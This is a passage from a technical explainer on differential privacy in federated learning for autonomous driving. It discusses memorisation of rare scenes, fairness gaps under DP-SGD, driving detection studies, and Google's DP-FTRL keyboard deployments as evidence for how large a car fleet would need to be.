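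Client-level DP clips each car's whole update, so ordinary driving can also reduce what the car contributes from a rare scene. Suppose an update has a part of length 4 from ordinary roads and, at right angles to it, a part of length 3 from a snowstorm. The whole update has length 5, so clipping it to 1 shortens the snowstorm part to 0.6. If three of 1,000 cars drove through the storm, together they move the average by 0.0018 in that direction. With σ = 1, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.001.

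### When accuracy requires memorising single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some of this loss is unavoidable. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, just as "bird" covers many species in many poses. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set contains many subpopulations with exactly one example each.

A model may be unable to classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example of it. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, learning from a single example helps because similar cases will appear again. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning from the example brings almost no benefit. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a model has to memorise both kinds of example to get the benefit.

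Feldman calls an example memorised if a model trained with it usually labels it correctly and a model trained without it usually does not. He calculates how much not memorising increases error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. The lowest achievable error with ten classes is about 15%, and a model that fits none of these single examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

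DP directly limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose one car in the fleet has recorded an overturned lorry, and models trained without that car recognise such a lorry 5% of the time. Under pure client-level DP with ε = 1, adding the car's data can raise this to at most 13.6%. With ε = 3, or with ε = 1 and three cars that recorded similar scenes, the limit rises to about 95%, which hardly restricts what the model can learn.

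The loss on eights came from the way DP-SGD achieves the privacy guarantee, since the guarantee itself would easily allow a model to learn them from 500 images at ε = 6.23. A better algorithm might therefore reduce the loss. But when only one vehicle has recorded a scene, the guarantee at a small ε prevents any algorithm from learning much about that scene without other data.

How much this matters for driving depends on whether rare scenes resemble common ones. A model that has seen thousands of upright lorries may recognise an overturned one without memorising it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)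 argues that memorising also helps models combine rare features. By that reasoning, a model that has memorised a horse-drawn cart and a flooded road might cope better with a cart on a flooded road.

### Does tuning remove the gap?

De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that the uneven loss arises mainly because researchers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for a model without DP. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). The table shows overall accuracy for three of the datasets, followed by the gap between two groups in percentage points. The groups are twos and eights, with about 90% of the eights removed from training; men and women in predictions of re-arrest; and people with and without glasses in face photographs.

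| Training | Digits | Re-arrest | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DP, tuned | 97.8%, gap 8.8 | 65.3%, gap 4.9 | 96.1%, gap 5.4 |
| DP, reused settings | 89.8%, gap 33.4 | 54.6%, gap 11.5 | 93.8%, gap 9.1 |
| DP, tuned | 91.9%, gap 36.3 | 64.8%, gap 2.7 | 94.4%, gap 9.3 |
| Global-Adapt, tuned | 92.3%, gap 25.6 | 64.6%, gap 2.6 | 94.6%, gap 8.0 |

Tuning removed the additional gap in the re-arrest data, so de Oliveira and colleagues were right about some cases. On digits and faces, tuning raised overall accuracy but did not narrow the gap, which an engineer looking only at the average would have missed. Choosing the best clipping bound alone did not reliably help either. The stated ε of 5 excludes the privacy budget that the tuning runs used.

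Global-Adapt, a method by Esipova and colleagues, scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. This preserves the direction of their average and keeps long gradients longer than short ones, whereas adaptive clipping only moves the clipping bound. Global-Adapt reduced the accuracy gap on digits from 36.3 to 25.6 points, still almost three times the gap without DP. On most of the other datasets, Demelius and colleagues found no clear improvement in the gap after tuning.

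### Data imbalance and weak features

Changing the clipping leaves other causes in place. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper bound on the loss for each group in a simple image network. The part of the bound due to noise is proportional to

1/(γ · Λ · F),

where γ is the group's share of the training data, Λ is smaller for groups whose gradients clipping shortens more, and F is the strength of the group's visual features relative to the noise. If rare scenes make up 2% of the data and are otherwise like ordinary ones, this part is 49 times as large for them. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound.

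The factor F explains why DP reduces accuracy more on some images than on others in the same class. On handwritten digits, most of the private model's errors were on badly written ones. Adding a wide blank border, which made each digit smaller in the image, reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% at ε = 3. A distant pedestrian likewise fills only a few pixels. However, the comparison did not include a model trained without DP, which would probably also be less accurate on small digits.

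Training on public data first can reduce the accuracy loss because it uses no privacy budget, but it helps less when the private data differ from the public data. Xu and Chen pre-trained ResNet-18 on small colour photographs and fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 91% without rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. Pre-training on public daytime images might also help less with night driving.

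Engineers often repeat rare examples during training, but they cannot simply do this under DP. If an image appears ten times in a batch, its total contribution can reach ten times the clipping bound, and the noise no longer hides it. Another proposal is to give each group of examples its own clipping bound, but this requires group labels during training, and a label such as "snow at night" can reveal when and where a car was driving.

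Some recent remedies address a different kind of unfairness. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) evens out different groups' exposure to privacy attacks, but slightly lowers accuracy and leaves existing accuracy gaps in place. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes a criterion for judging whether privacy budgets are fair, given what each group loses under DP. Neither approach would by itself make a car better at recognising rare hazards.

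### What driving studies report

No federated driving study appears to have published accuracy under DP for night driving, rare kinds of road user or near-collisions. The closest results are in *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025), which tested object detectors in different weather and measured their mean average precision (mAP). This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and its maximum is 1.

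Four simulated clients first trained on FACET, a set of 32,000 real photographs labeled with people's skin tone. Adding per-image DP with ε = 1 reduced mAP from 0.638 to 0.461. The loss was again uneven, as the gap in detection rates between skin-tone groups widened from 0.236 to 0.288.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 clear-weather images from the CARLA simulator and tested them in cloud, rain and fog. In the heaviest cloud, the mAP was 0.34 without DP and 0.22 with it. This 35% relative loss is larger than the 28% loss on FACET, but the images and training also differed, so cloud may not be the reason. In the densest fog, every method except RESFL fell below 0.10, which left little accuracy for DP to reduce.

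These results show how a private model performs in weather missing from its fine-tuning data, but not whether DP suppresses the influence of the few rainy or foggy examples that a fleet does collect. RESFL reached an mAP of 0.39 in the heaviest cloud, but Wasif and colleagues claim no DP guarantee for it, so its score does not show that a model trained with DP can stay accurate in bad weather.

Existing data could be used to measure directly how much more accuracy DP removes in rare conditions than in common ones. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) counts the images in BDD100K, a public driving dataset, by weather and time of day. Of about 70,000 labelled images, 26,158 show clear nights, 2,522 show snow at night, and 384 show rain at dawn or dusk. The paper also divides the dataset among eight simulated vehicles, one of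 which has 5,721 cars in its images but only 20 riders and 17 motorcycles. Researchers could train a detector on such a split with and without DP, then score each condition separately.

Cherukuri and colleagues did not use DP, and they left out classes with too few examples, including wheelchair users, police vehicles and ambulances in another dataset, nuScenes. This is reasonable when a model cannot learn those classes anyway, but a DP study that did the same would exclude the road users that DP is most likely to affect.

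### What a safety evaluation should report

A safety evaluation should report accuracy with and without DP for each important condition, and show the worst result as prominently as the average. In the worked example, the main finding would be the fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% in rare scenes. The evaluation should also count missed hazards and false alarms separately, because failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for a shadow have different consequences.

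Measuring accuracy in rare situations requires enough rare test scenes. If 2% of scenes are rare, a random test set of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% on those 20 would mean six more errors, which could be chance. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within five points takes about 385 rare scenes, or more than 19,000 scenes drawn at random. Testers should instead collect rare scenes deliberately and weight them by their true frequency when calculating average accuracy. They should also choose which conditions to test in advance, because among 20 conditions with no real loss, about one would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

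Accuracy in a rare condition also depends on how many vehicles contributed training data for it. Under client-level DP, a model trained on ten thousand snow images from two cars has only two contributions to learn from, while the same number of images from 500 cars gives it 500. If testers use private recordings from the fleet, the accuracy figures for small groups can reveal something about individual drivers, so noise must be added to those figures too. Dedicated test drives with the participants' consent avoid this problem.

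## Fleet size and the evidence from phone keyboards

Driving experiments with federated learning and DP mostly simulate a hundred vehicles or fewer, while a large carmaker has millions of cars on the road. Under central DP, the noise in an averaged update is inversely proportional to the number of clients, so small simulations can overstate a whole fleet's accuracy loss. Phone keyboards provide evidence from millions of clients. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced a Spanish next-word model for Gboard, Google's keyboard. To Google's knowledge, this was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal DP guarantee.

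### 6,500 phones in every round

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* describes more than twenty later models, which suggest the next word or rank candidate words. The models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. In each round, the server combined clipped updates from at least 6,500 phones and added noise with σ = 7. Training took 430 to 3,600 rounds.

The privacy guarantee covers all the data on one phone. ε ranged from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The same noise gives an ε of about 2.9 to 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the value common in driving studies. An attacker who sees every intermediate model and wrongly flags 1% of non-contributors as contributors could correctly identify at most about 5% of contributors at the lower end of this range and 35% at the upper end.

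Google compared the new models with their predecessors in live tests. The table shows some of the next-word models, with ε calculated from the paper's own privacy measure.

| Model | Phones (millions) | Rounds | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Change in accuracy (%) | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 6.4 | +12.49 | Word-sequence statistics |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 13.7 | +7.82 | Word-sequence statistics |
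| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 6.2 | +0.29 | Neural network without DP |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 10.3 | +0.40 | Neural network without DP |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 11.2 | +0.11 | Neural network without DP |

The private models were about as accurate as the neural networks they replaced. US users picked the private models' suggestions 0.39% less often, while Brazilian users picked them 0.18% more often. These comparisons don't show the effect of DP alone, because the private models started from pre-training on public web text and the paper does not report whether their predecessors did.

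Google's choice of noise also helped keep the loss small. Its engineers first use small simulations to find the most noise that still gives a good model. They then increase the number of phones and σ in proportion, which strengthens the privacy guarantee without changing the noise in the average. In tests on more than three language tasks, 500 phones with σ = 0.54 and 6,500 phones with σ = 7 gave similar quality. In both cases, the noise in each averaged parameter was about C/930. Ten cars would need σ = 0.011 to match that, which is too low to give meaningful privacy.

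With few clients, accuracy falls instead. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) tested next-word prediction on posts from a programming website, with 100 users per round. Accuracy fell from about 25% without DP to 21% with their new method, even though the privacy guarantee was weak (user-level ε of 18.7). To keep accuracy at 24.5%, they had to reduce σ to 0.149. By Google's scaling rule, reaching σ = 7 at the same accuracy would take about 4,700 users per round.

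### Noise that cancels in later rounds

Google trained these models with DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues introduced. FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", a way of training in which each new model depends on the sum of all gradients so far. The noise in this sum therefore matters more than the noise in any single round.

If the server adds independent noise in every round, the sum after 2,000 rounds contains 2,000 noise terms, whose combined standard deviation is about 45 times that of one term. DP-FTRL instead correlates the noise across rounds by adding it to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. To get the sum of the first seven rounds, the server adds the noisy totals for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the result contains three noise terms instead of seven. At round 8, a single block for rounds 1–8 replaces all three, so the new model contains one new noise term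 and none of the old ones.

Each update now enters several blocks, so the noise on each block must be larger. Over 2,000 rounds, an update can enter up to 11 blocks, so protecting a phone that takes part once requires √11, or about 3.3, times as much noise on each block. But the running sum at round 2,000 combines only six blocks, so its total noise is still about 5.5 times smaller than with independent noise at the same guarantee.

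This calculation assumes no random selection of clients. DP-SGD usually needs it to reach a small ε, but a keyboard server cannot select phones uniformly at random. Phones train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so some are available much more often than others. DP-FTRL's guarantee holds for any order of participation, even one that an attacker chooses. A car that connects only when parked at home would have the same protection as one that connects every hour, provided the same participation limit applies to both.

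### How often one device may take part

The guarantee depends on the maximum number of rounds in which one device takes part and the minimum number of rounds between two of its contributions. The spacing matters because two contributions from the same device can fall in the same block and change that block's sum by 2C instead of C.

In a training run of eight rounds, a phone that takes part only in round 1 affects four blocks by C each, so μ is √4/σ, or 2/σ. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 2, it affects two blocks by C and three by 2C. The squares of these amounts add up to 14C², so μ is √14/σ, or about 3.7/σ. If it takes part in rounds 1 and 5, its contributions share only the block for all eight rounds, and μ is about 3.2/σ.

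Google enforces the spacing with a timer on each phone. For Spanish in Spain, a 24-hour timer kept each phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart. A six-day timer raised that minimum to 526 rounds. Together with slightly fewer total rounds, this reduced ε from 8.9 to 5.37.

The number of phones limits how long the gap between a phone's turns can be. With 4.21 million phones and 6,500 per round, each phone has to return after about 647 rounds on average, or the server runs out of eligible phones. Using more phones per round makes each phone take part more often, but in Google's calculations the benefit of the larger group usually outweighs this drawback.

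### What Google has reported since

By early 2024, Google had brought ε below 1 for some models. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ε = 0.994 for the Portuguese model in Brazil. Each training round used more than 12,000 phones, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, replaced the blocks with a method that subtracts a gradually shrinking share of earlier noise in each round. It needs less memory and works well even if engineers misjudge the gap between contributions. The table shows results with this method.

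| Model | Phones (millions) | Phones per round | Most contributions per phone | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 6,000 | 6 | 8.19 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 6,500 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 | 6,500 | 5 | 3.93 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.98 |

The largest population has by far the strongest guarantee, although the number of rounds also differs. Next-word accuracy was similar to that of the private comparison models. By May 2025, Google had replaced all its remaining federated keyboard models with DP versions. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) also reports that initial training on artificial chat text from large language models gave 22.8% higher accuracy than web text before private training, but only slightly higher accuracy afterwards.

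*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to secure hardware on a server instead of training the model themselves. The hardware can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can check the differential privacy calculation. However, such hardware has known security weaknesses.

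If the server has all the data before training starts, it can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the largest number of contributions from one phone from eight to three and raised the smallest gap between them from 561 rounds to 1,822. The same privacy budget then required σ = 5.16 instead of 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with an ε of about 4.1 matched the production model (ε of about 7.5) on the main typing measures.

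The new system also reached more people. Under the old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. Another 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

### How large a fleet of cars would have to be

The keyboard results allow a rough estimate for cars. Suppose a carmaker copies Google's 2023 settings, with 6,500 cars per round, σ = 7 and 2,000 rounds, and spaces each car's contributions as evenly as possible. The block method then gives the guarantees below. The same calculation reproduces the published values for the German and Brazilian models.

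| Cars able to train | Rounds between contributions | Most contributions per car | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15 | 134 | 16 | Over 200 |
| 1 million | 153 | 14 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 10 million | 1,538 | 2 | 0.64 | 4 |

Newer noise methods would improve these figures, but not enough for the smallest fleet. The relevant fleet size is the number of cars that can train, rather than the number sold. Thomaz (2026), in *Mixed Confidential Federated Learning as a Service for Vehicles*, expects only high-end vehicles to be able to train on board at first. Training a separate model for each country or camera generation would divide the fleet further, as Google's separate language models do with phones.

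Driving models are often larger than keyboard models. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* gives an example of 200 megabytes, or about 50 million parameters at four bytes each. With the same clipping bound and σ, its noise vector would be 2.8 times as long as that of a keyboard model with 6.4 million parameters. Using 2.8 times as many cars per round would restore the ratio of noise to signal. But in a fleet of a million, each car would take part up to 37 times, and μ would rise from 2.1 to about 4.8, a level that offers almost no protection. Training only about 2 million LoRA parameters, as Travagliati and Merani did for pedestrian paths, would avoid this increase.

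A car records far more data than a phone keyboard, which can make each update more reliable. But a few cars with very large datasets cannot replace a large fleet, because each car still sends only one clipped update per round.

Much of the driving data also lacks labels. This is a central problem in *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, Ghafir and Viala Bellander's thesis project with Zenseact. On a keyboard, the next word the user types is the label. Trajectory prediction has a similar advantage, because a few seconds later the car has recorded where the other vehicles went. For object detection, a person or an automatic system has to mark the pedestrians, and errors in automatic labels would add to the accuracy lost to DP.

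Drivers in one country share a language, but their cars may encounter very different roads and weather. A larger fleet does not remove the clipping bias that these differences cause, but it helps with rare situations if more cars encounter them. For example, if the share of cars that drive through snow stays the same as the fleet grows, the snow signal in the average stays the same while the noise shrinks.

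DP-FTRL works with cars that connect irregularly, but it cannot learn from cars that never finish a round. If these are mostly cheaper cars or cars in rural areas, the model will work less well for their drivers even without noise. Google's solution of uploading the training data first takes little bandwidth for typed text. For a car's sensor recordings, it would work only with small selections and would lose much of the bandwidth saving of federated training.

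Google's published ε values hold only if the server adds the noise correctly. Drivers have reason to doubt that carmakers will always protect their data. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) reports on tests of 21 vehicles and 30 companion apps, which found that some of the world's largest advertising companies received driver data. If each car had to add its own noise, an average over 6,500 cars would be as noisy as an average over 81 cars with a trusted server. Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. Google used it for two models in 2023 but found that it made training notably slower.

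The Spanish and Portuguese keyboard models predict the next word correctly only about 14% of the time, but users can ignore a bad suggestion. If a driving model misses a pedestrian, the result can be fatal. Google can also release a keyboard model to millions of people and measure whether they type more slowly, while a carmaker cannot test a braking model by counting crashes. A small average drop in accuracy on keyboards is therefore weak evidence that the same drop would be acceptable in cars, especially in rare situations.

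The right baseline for a private model also depends on what data the company could use without DP. Privacy rules had limited training for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard to user data from 2018 or earlier. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that DP allowed the developers to train on newer typing. A carmaker that cannot otherwise use its customers' recordings should compare a private fleet model with one trained only on test drives and public data. The private model could be better even if DP lowers its accuracy by several points.

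### No known deployment in cars

No carmaker or supplier appears to have stated publicly that it trains driving models with both federated learning and DP, so there is no fleet size or privacy budget to compare with Google's. *From Pilot to Production*, a conference abstract, describes most federated learning in transport as still being at the pilot stage.

The closest deployment is NVIDIA's, which has been in production for over a year and has produced a dozen driving models, including ones for traffic signs, obstacles and trajectories. Most did as well as locally trained models or better. But its two clients are training systems rather than cars, and they hold data from different countries. They take turns training the model, which lets NVIDIA use data that it is not allowed to move across borders.

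NVIDIA's description does not mention DP. Client-level DP would make little sense with two clients, since it would have to hide the contribution of an entire data centre. Each data centre could instead limit the influence of each car whose recordings it holds and add noise during its own training. The number of cars, rather than the number of data centres, would then determine how much noise the model could tolerate.
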